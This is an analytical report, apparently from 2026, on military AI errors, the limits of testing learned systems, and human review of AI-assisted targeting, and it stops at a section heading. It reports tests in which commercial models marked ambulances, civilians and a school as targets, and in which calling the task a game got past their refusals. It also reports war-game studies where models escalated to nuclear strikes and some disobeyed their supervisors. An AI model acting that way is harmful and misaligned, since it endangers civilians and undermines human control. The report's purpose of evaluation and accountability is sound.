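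That account is preliminary. It came from three people familiar with the inquiry's first findings, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Figures from the US Congress's research service still listed the three losses as friendly fire in September 2026 (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*), but they do not establish who fired or why.

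If the newspaper is right, no automated launcher was involved. Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace, and one had killed six American soldiers at a command post in a port. The sky was full of aircraft, missiles and drones. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* reports that investigators were checking whether the American jets were sending valid identification signals, whether the Kuwaitis knew their planned routes, and whether the two forces could talk to each other. They were also examining interference from the many radars and jammers in the area.

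Investigators found much the same failures in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases. A person who pulls the trigger still depends on radar, coded replies and somebody else's flying plan. The shooter in this case may also have fired because a controller had already declared the jets hostile. The case weakens the idea that taking automation out of the launcher would prevent such shootings, but it can't show whether automation makes them more or less common.

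The cause of a more recent crash is even less certain. A US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot survived. An Iranian news agency first credited Iranian air defences but withdrew the story, and Iran's military then claimed that another American F-16 had shot the plane down by mistake (Arab News, *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*). American news organisations, citing unnamed sources, reported that US investigators were considering friendly fire (Enikos, *Έρευνα για το ενδεχόμενο κατάρριψης αμερικανικού F-16 από φίλια πυρά*, 2026). The US military had not announced a cause.

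### What the four views explain in these cases

Some of the faults in these accidents could have been fixed, which supports the case for technical control. Crowe's proposed altitude display would have cost little compared with a cruiser. A clear warning that identification replies had stopped might have saved the first Super Hornet, because the new watch team would have learned what the old one knew. But the history of Aegis is harder to reconcile with that case. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out that the Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions in service, with far better sensors and networks than the Vincennes had in 1988. Each new network gave the crew another way to recognise a friendly aircraft, but also another piece of equipment whose failure they had to know about. Engineers also cannot make an enemy missile identify itself, so a missing reply will always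 be ambiguous as long as a friendly aircraft's equipment can fail.

Perrow's theory fits the Gettysburg shooting best. A helicopter landing, a radio network, a change of watch and a new order to some jets were largely unrelated, but together they kept the crew from recognising two friendly aircraft. The crew then had very little time. In Perrow's pure system accident, however, nobody does anything seriously wrong. The Gettysburg's crew had seen the identification faults for weeks, and investigators concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The theory fits the Vincennes case less well. Events there were tightly coupled, but the sensors worked, and people made the decisive errors in reading them.

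The theory of high reliability organisations explains most of what went wrong on the Gettysburg. Nobody made sure that the new team knew about a broken safeguard, nobody challenged the captain forcefully enough, and the ship had barely practised with the group it was defending. The theory also explains why easy exercises left Patriot crews unready to doubt their computer. It explains less well how crews can keep up good habits when a war separates the ships and shortens the training. Scharre had used the crews of Aegis ships like the Gettysburg as his example of disciplined supervision. A supporter of the theory could say that the Gettysburg's crew had lost that discipline, but no accident could be evidence against the theory if every accident is treated as a lapse in discipline.

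The procurement view best explains the Patriot case. Designers had chosen the broad criteria that led the system to classify a Tornado jet as a missile, and the crew could do little to change them. The view also explains why much of the American fleet had the same identification fault. But it can't explain why the Gettysburg fired, because other ships had the fault too, and most of the more than 30 US warships in the fighting around the Red Sea did not shoot at American jets. No one yet knows whether design contributed to the Kuwaiti shootings.

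All four views are harder to test because armed forces publish the errors that crews miss but seldom those they catch. According to Air Force Times, the Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet that night but did not fire at it. When a crew on another ship targets a friendly aircraft but holds fire, there is no wreckage and usually no public investigation, so nobody outside the Navy can compare how many errors crews catch with how many they miss. Human review of AI-generated targets is hard to assess for the same reason, since a wrong recommendation that an analyst rejects may leave no trace.

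## Can testing show that a learned system is safe enough for war?

Armed forces try to find a machine's errors in tests because crews have so little time to catch them in use. They have long tested engines, fuses and ordinary software. Learned systems are harder to test, partly because nobody can fully specify what they should do, and partly because demonstrating a very low failure rate takes more trials than most programmes could run.

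### What changes when behaviour is learned

Testers normally compare what a machine does with what its specification requires. Nobody can write a complete specification for a program that recognises targets, because nobody can list every pattern of pixels that could show a tank, an ambulance or a man with his hands up. Developers instead train a neural network on labelled pictures, adjusting it until it reproduces the labels.

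The network may reproduce the labels for the wrong reason. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood on churned mud and most of the lorries on roads, a network can score well by recognising mud. Human spotters tend to confuse lorries with tanks at long range or in poor light, so testers know to check those conditions. But the network might mislabel a close, well-lit tank because it is parked on a road, and give the wrong label a high confidence score.

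Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it has to work. The difference can be obvious, such as snow or a cage that a crew has welded over a tank's turret, but a change in the mix of objects can also make a system's alarms less reliable. For example, a network might recognise 95 per cent of tanks and mistake 2 per cent of tractors for tanks. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 98 per cent of its alarms are real tanks. In farmland with a hundred tractors for every tank, the same network's figure falls to about 32 per cent.

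Updates also make earlier test results unreliable. An engineer can usually replace a faulty valve without changing the rest of the engine, but retraining a network to correct one mistake adjusts settings throughout it and may change its answers to unrelated questions.

### Three million clean trials

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, testers look for the *p* that would make such a record only 5 per cent likely:

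(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table shows how many failure-free trials each claim needs and how long they would take at one a minute, day and night.

| Failure rate to support | Clean trials needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 months |
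| One in a million | 3,000,000 | Nearly 6 years |

If one failure occurs during testing, the number of trials required in the last row rises to about 4.7 million. In practice, developers would correct the fault and have to restart the count with the new version. A developer who releases a new version every two months would need about 50,000 trials a day to support a failure rate of one in a million for each version.

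The more work a system does, the lower its error rate has to be. A system that classifies 10,000 objects a day makes about one error a day if its error rate is one in 10,000, and about one every hundred days if the rate is one in a million.

A more modest aim is to show that the machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. If a trained crew misidentified one aircraft in a hundred, 300 trials without an error would support a claim that the machine was at least as good. This is a reasonable standard for many military tasks, and testers can meet it. But they first need to know how often crews make mistakes, and they can't learn that from published accident records.

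### Why battlefield trials fall short

The 3/*n* rule requires independent trials, and military trials usually come in batches. A drone that takes 200 pictures on one flight takes them all in the same light, over the same ground and with the same dirt on the lens. If *m* is the number of pictures in a batch and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then *n* pictures are worth roughly

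*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With fifty such flights and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 pictures are worth about 480. A clean record would then support a failure rate of about one in 160, where the raw count suggests one in 3,300.

Tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have the same weakness. Scale AI, a company that evaluates such models, worked with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, to write 400 foreign-policy scenarios and expand them into 60,000 prompts, or 150 variations on each scenario. If a model answers all the variations on a scenario in much the same way, the test is closer to 400 trials than to 60,000. The designers also measured tendencies instead of marking answers right or wrong, because many of the scenarios have no single correct answer.

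Trials must also be representative, which is harder to arrange. Imagine a recogniser that fails once in a million times in every condition its testers tried. One per cent of its work in war takes place in conditions they did not try, and there it fails one time in ten. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Nearly all the failures come from the untested one per cent, and three million clean trials in the other conditions would give no hint of them.

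Self-driving cars show how easily learned systems can fail even when testing is open and plentiful. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) uses the cars' failures as evidence about AI in weapons and calls for more partnerships in testing. She notes that most of the cars' development and deployment has taken place in San Francisco. American companies must at least report certain crashes to a federal regulator, and their cars drive in real traffic every day. Few weapons operate that often in the conditions they are meant for, and an enemy can deliberately change those conditions.

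Simulation can supply millions of cheap trials. GAO, the congressional watchdog, has recommended that the Pentagon test weapons repeatedly during development with digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular system. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's report, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Simulations are good at finding failures but are much weaker evidence that none remain, because every trial omits whatever the programmers left out of the simulated world. The AI company Anthropic similarly cautioned that its tests of how well its models perform intelligence and targeting tasks used synthetic data that was not fully realistic.

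### What mathematical proof can establish

Formal verification uses proof instead of trials. For example, one unit of a neural network might take two inputs, *a* and *b*, and output 2*a* − *b*, or zero if that is negative. If *a* is always between 1.0 and 1.2, and *b* between 0.5 and 0.7, the highest possible output is 2 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.9. A weapon that fires only when the output exceeds 2 therefore can't fire for any inputs in these ranges. The proof covers all of the infinitely many possible inputs, which no number of trials could do.

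A verification program carries such limits through the network one layer at a time. The limits usually grow looser at each layer, until they no longer rule anything out. An exact method has to consider each unit both on and off, and thirty units allow more than a billion combinations. Engineers have completed useful proofs for small networks with a few inputs, including experimental ones that advise aircraft on how to avoid each other, but large language models have billions of settings.

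Besides size, another obstacle is defining what to prove. With image recognisers, engineers usually try to prove that no tiny change to a given picture will change its label. If the network has labelled an ambulance as a troop carrier, such a proof guarantees that it will also mislabel slightly altered versions of that picture. A commander would want proof that the network never marks a civilian as a target, but that would require a mathematical definition of what civilians look like, and developers turned to training because they didn't have one.

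Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, draw a related comparison with arms inspection. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are developing methods to work out what the parts of a network do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet produce evidence all experts would accept.

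Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around a network. Engineers could prove that a drone never releases a bomb whose calculated landing point lies outside a set area, whatever target the network has picked. The proof would assume that the navigation data and the map are correct, and it would not catch a mistake in the requirement itself. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its written requirements and still crashed the spacecraft, so it might well have passed a proof against them.

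### Monitors and narrow operating conditions

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences. A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks the system as it runs and can stop it. A Belfer Center paper describes systems that pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on a humanitarian site.

Adding a monitor to catch a recogniser's errors can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If the recogniser errs once in 1,000 times and the monitor misses one in 100 of those errors, one error in 100,000 gets through. Demonstrating that rate for the whole system would take 300,000 error-free trials. Testing the two parts separately would take 3,000 error-free trials of the recogniser, plus 300 errors that testers feed to the monitor, all of which it must catch. However, errors that testers invent may differ from those that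 occur in use. A monitor that learned from the same pictures as the recogniser may also miss the errors the recogniser makes.

The most convincing monitors check simple quantities that ordinary software can measure, such as position, speed or running time. At Dhahran, a program that required a restart after twelve hours would have kept the Patriot's timing error within safe limits, even if nobody had known about the fault.

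Narrow conditions also make representative testing possible. A gun that defends a ship on the open sea, and fires only at small objects approaching fast and low, will meet far fewer kinds of object than a drone searching a town, so testers can try most of them. If the gun also shuts off automatically near a coast or an airport, distribution shift leads to no shot instead of a wrong one. This is probably the best technical answer to the problem of learned systems, although the crew can be killed if the gun does not fire at an incoming missile. It also suits the simplest targets. No instrument measures whether a person is a civilian, so a monitor that looks for civilians needs its own learned recogniser and has to pass the same tests.

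### Commercial models that pick targets

In November 2026, the American evaluation company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), which mainly tests whether general-purpose AI models refuse when a user asks them to find targets. The tests covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

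For the first test, the researchers built a three-dimensional computer model of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists and ambulances. They took pictures of the scene from almost 200 positions, as three kinds of drone would see it, and asked the models to mark military targets. Given a plain request, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of its responses and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79 per cent, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians.

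In the second test, the models surveyed the battlefield and reported whether people were visible. The researchers followed each positive report with a simulated strike and a picture of the result. Most models kept reporting after seeing casualties. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, and 20 of its reports led to a picture of the aftermath. In one sequence, Opus 5.5 refused about 90 per cent of the time, but only about 20 per cent when the researchers made the same pictures look like a video game.

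The third test used real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands next to a military compound. American missiles reportedly hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Each model received the request 32 times. The counts for the school, shown below with a result from the drone test, come from NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg report.

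| Test and model | Plain request | When told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the school: Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Marked the school: three OpenAI models | 0 of 32 each | 9, 11 and 13 of 32 |
| Marked at least one target in drone images: Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |

By the 3/*n* rule, 32 responses without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 9 per cent. But when the researchers called the exercise a game, the OpenAI models marked the school in 28 to 41 per cent of responses. The rule covers only trials like those already run, and that one false sentence in the prompt had changed the conditions. A human analyst would be very unlikely to start marking a school because somebody called the work a game. The 32 responses also concern a single place, so they can't show how the models would treat other schools.

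Results changed just as sharply between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 per cent of its satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. Over the same period the figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. An armed force that had tested last year's version of either model would have badly misjudged this year's. Vals AI links the rise in Claude's figure to Anthropic's January 2026 rewrite of the document that sets out how its models should behave. The timing fits, but the tests can't separate the rewrite's effect from that of the other changes Anthropic made between the two versions.

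A response that marks "at least one target" may contain no error, because marking the compound in Minab as a military target is correct. An officer who wants help finding targets might count a refusal as the failure. Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models picked targets, whether their choices complied with the law of war, or how they would perform in a real military workflow. It tested commercial models and had no access to the versions that companies supply to governments. The study is good evidence that refusals in these models are an unreliable safeguard, but weaker evidence about how often a military system built on one of them would choose the wrong target.

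Anthropic told Bloomberg that the examples clearly break its rules, and that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards. A Pentagon official would not comment on the study but said the department remained committed to rigorously verifying its intelligence.

General-purpose models may be too slow to guide an attack as it happens, and too large for a drone's computer. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers saw a more immediate danger in using these models to label large amounts of combat video, which developers could then use to train smaller targeting systems. If the labelling model marked ambulances as targets, the smaller system would probably learn to do the same. Testers who used the same model to label their test pictures would count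 those errors as correct answers.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested models as advisers or leaders in a crisis, where a mistake could be much worse. In the best-known recent study, described in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), strategy professor Kenneth Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reports that the models played 21 games over 329 turns, with options from surrender and diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war.

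At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). None of the models chose accommodation or surrender, according to Payne's university, King's College London. When one side crossed a nuclear threshold, the other usually escalated in return. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, sometimes limiting its strikes to military targets or avoiding cities.

The result fits earlier ones. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 study in which all five models tested, including GPT-4, tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and models with better reasoning were no safer. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, scored models on how they treated civilian and dual-use targets in a simulated conflict, which brought the testing closer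 to international law.

Three studies with different models and similar results are reasonable evidence that language models readily escalate in games of this kind. They provide little evidence about how often a model would give bad advice in a real crisis. Payne's scenarios were extreme, and the regimes in them often faced a first strike or annihilation, as Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out. Nobody can check the games against reality, because there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

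Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He worries more about the models that armed forces already use to advise human strategists. To test that danger, researchers would have to measure how a model's advice changes people's decisions, which games between models can't do.

### Who does the testing

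AI companies mostly design their own safety tests. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that these tests leave out military decision support and international law, although the companies' models already help to select and rank targets. That leaves much of this testing to governments, but the United States has been cutting the office that independently checks its weapon tests.

The armed services run their own tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the major ones and reports on the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). An official put its previous staff at 94. GAO later counted 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 had been filled, according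 to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

In June 2026 GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth" of the office's oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes on the office's list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some left because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The list included only 15 of about 110 fast-track weapons projects. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for emerging technologies, while adding units for cyber and space.

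Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by DefenseScoop said the change would return the office to the oversight role that Congress had intended. In November 2025, Hegseth argued more broadly that the Pentagon should accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in fighting. He has a point, because soldiers can die while they wait for officials to finish testing a defence against drones. GAO identified a danger that faulty weapons would reach troops, but no case in which one had.

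The argument for speed works best for faults that show up quickly and do little harm. The first users of a radio that fails once in twenty uses will find out within days. But if a targeting system attacks the wrong people once in 10,000 uses, its first hundred users could each run it fifty times, and there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that none of them saw the fault.

Outsiders can now see less of the testing that remains. On 30 July 2026 the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. This is plausible, since the reports describe faults in particular weapons, but they were also one of the public's two main sources on how those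 weapons were performing.

The Pentagon has also struggled to staff its Responsible AI Division. According to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, a summary of another GAO report, the division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were still incomplete in April. The department agreed that it should deal with the shortage, but officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

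## Does human review catch wrong intelligence and wrong targets when AI speeds up the work?

Tests can't show that a learned system will make very few mistakes in war, so armed forces rely on people to check its output before anyone acts on it. An officer with a list of buildings to bomb has far more time to check than an air-defence crew with a missile approaching, and can study a photograph, call a colleague or postpone a doubtful target. AI can remove that extra time by producing targets and reports faster than people can check them. In 2026 human review failed before an American strike on an Iranian school, and stopped the boarding of a Chinese ship only at the last moment. A Russian drone that killed three people in Ukraine seems to have selected its final target without human review.

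### From a database record to an approved strike

A planned strike on a building usually starts with a database record of where the building is and what it is for. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplies these records and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency provides satellite images to confirm them. The regional command then works out the coordinates for the weapon, according to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, which retells a New York Times report. Staff also consider whether the target suits the operation's aims and whether civilians are nearby, and a commander approves or rejects the target.

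AI operates mainly between the database and the commander. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources, according to Focus' *Провал розвідки і технологій*. Planners used it to generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war with Iran, the Washington Post reported that March. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven cut much of this work to minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has said that people keep final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

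A reviewer can compare a target's record with a recent image, check when the record was last updated and look for signs of civilian use, but can do little about information they were never shown.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent. Bloomberg published a similar figure in early 2024 for how often the software recognised a tank in an image, so the number may be at least two years old. If it comes from that test, it measures one task under particular conditions. Planners also relied on records that people had made years earlier, so the figure doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the targets in Iran were wrong.

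### Twenty-nine minutes per target

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Suppose that a command had to review 1,000 targets every day and had 20 reviewers on duty at all times. Each target would get

20 × 24 × 60 / 1,000 = 28.8 minutes

of one reviewer's time. A second check by another person would leave about 14 minutes for each. If the reviewers rejected one proposal in five, they would have to look at 1,250 to approve 1,000, and a single check would get 23 minutes.

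The 20 reviewers are only an example, and Central Command must have reviewed many of the first day's targets before the bombing began. But officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened that earlier review too.

A reviewer with 29 minutes can notice a football pitch in a satellite image, but probably can't find out who wrote the record, what they based it on and whether another agency disagrees. If that fuller check takes two hours, 20 reviewers can complete 240 a day. They could instead use about 83 of their 480 hours to look at every target for five minutes, then fully check the 200 or so that looked most doubtful.

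Wrong strikes can also increase faster than the number of targets, because hurried reviewers miss more errors. Suppose one proposed target in a hundred is wrong. At 100 targets a day, with reviewers who catch nine errors in ten, a wrong target gets through about once every ten days. If the pace rises to 1,000 a day and reviewers catch only seven errors in ten, three wrong targets get through every day, thirty times as many as before.

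### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and no other country in the war is known to use them. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

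Satellite images also show that in 2013 the school shared a military compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that by 2016 a fence separated the two. Images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. As of 21 September 2026, the Pentagon had not released the report of the investigation it began in March, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work.

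Almost all explanations of how the school became a target come from anonymous officials. In March, people briefed on the preliminary findings told the New York Times that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems had carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had approved some of the targets in those records anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

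In September, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. They said others reviewed the building in later years without updating the targeting database. They also said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence, but it did not do so in this case.

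Nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm looked at the site before the strike. The administration had cut those teams by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are compatible, but they point to different remedies. A warning that a record is old does not show what has changed, and a long target list may contain hundreds of old records. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 records carried the warning and three of those 300 were wrong. Since 99 in 100 of the flagged records would be correct, a commander might soon start ignoring the warning. But the same 20 reviewers could have given all 300 a two-hour check in 30 hours. Commanders may have wanted to hit everything at once, before the Iranians could disperse, but a strike on a building can usually wait another day or two.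 The analyst's note would have been more useful than a general warning because it concerned this site, and using it required only a link between two databases.

People disagree about how much AI contributed. Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, said in March that nobody could yet rule out that AI had failed to identify the school as a school. The officials who spoke in September blamed overreliance on AI, among other things. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

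Planners without Maven could have taken the same wrong entry from the same database, but they would have prepared fewer targets in the time and might have studied each one for longer. AI therefore probably mattered mostly because it sped up the work and because some staff thought it was checking something it wasn't.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's original Maven project, held the command responsible, saying there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Armed forces with that shortage have few experienced reviewers to slow the software down.

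The officials described an accumulation of small failures, which sounds like one of Perrow's system accidents. But those happen in tightly coupled systems, and this one was loosely coupled, because people had at least six years to correct the record. The unconnected databases fit the view that accidents originate in design and procurement. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams support the high reliability theorists, who would expect more accidents once an organisation removes the people whose job is to look for trouble.

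### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

Review did catch an error later that spring, but very late. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

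Dozens of outlets repeated the story, but the only public evidence is still the accounts of CNN's four unnamed sources. Two described armed personnel preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air (Menon, *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, 2026). Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

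Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, and that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then reportedly used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

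The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who saw a chatbot's answer on a screen might have asked where it came from, but this report looked like any other in the standard format, which commanders were used to trusting. The format of NORAD's line checks caused a similar problem in June 1980.

A false report can become more convincing when it circulates widely, because an officer may take colleagues' agreement as confirmation even though they are all relying on the same chatbot's answer.

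One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a judgement about what China would have done. A boarding party might have found ordinary cargo and left with an apology, or it might have met armed resistance. Even without a war, boarding a Chinese ship on false evidence would have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

This near miss is only moderate evidence that human review works. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that outsiders don't know what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. The safeguard worked as intended if a rule required officials to trace the claim to its source before a boarding, but if one officer just happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through.

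The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* also reports that different parts of the government use different tools and check them to different standards.

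According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, several sources said that younger analysts, who are used to chatbots, are more likely to trust them without enough questioning. The sources gave only their impressions, but experiments on automation bias make the claim plausible. Some older officials added that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster.

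More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's AI service, GenAI.mil, within five months, and they entered tens of millions of prompts. If the total was 20 million and one prompt in a million put a false claim into a formal intelligence report, there would have been 20 such reports, or about one a week. Most prompts probably concern routine office work, so the real rate could be much lower, but nobody has published a count.

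### A drone that chose its own target

In Ukraine, a weapon reportedly made its final choice of target after human review was no longer possible. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city close to the front, and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the New York Times report of 24 August that made the case widely known.

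Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage told the newspaper that operators had sent the drone to that station. Once the drone was there, its software picked the object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The drone hit the wall of a nearby building instead.

The deaths are well established, but the evidence that the drone chose its own target varies in strength. 24 Chasa's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си* reports that the wreck contained a camera and a small computer but no antenna for contact with an operator. The missing antenna is weak evidence by itself, because a drone can also fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates without an operator.

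Better evidence came from two other drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Journalists saw both, and each contained a commercial Nvidia computer. Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Ukrainian specialists read unencrypted code and stored images of terrain from one of these computers. Experts concluded that the developers had trained its software to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

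This evidence makes it likely that Russia was testing such weapons around Zaporizhzhia, but it is weaker evidence of what happened in the last seconds of this flight. The people who examined the wreckage were also working for or with one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting AI.

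It is doubtful whether this was an accident, because somebody chose to attack a petrol station in a city, where civilian deaths could be expected. The drone also missed the object it had apparently picked, so the three people may have died because of poor steering, which can also happen with a human pilot. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well AI recognises targets.

The case is more informative about when review can take place. In earlier systems, an operator usually chose the target and the software steered the drone over the last stretch. In this system, a person seems to have approved only a place. Without a link to the drone, nobody could have seen people at the pumps and called off the strike. Reviewers could have spent all day checking the target before launch and still not known who would be there when the drone arrived.

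Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous weapons against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister said those tests killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends. If the drone reaches its target, using such a weapon against an isolated depot is safer than using it on a city street.

### Using AI to check the targets

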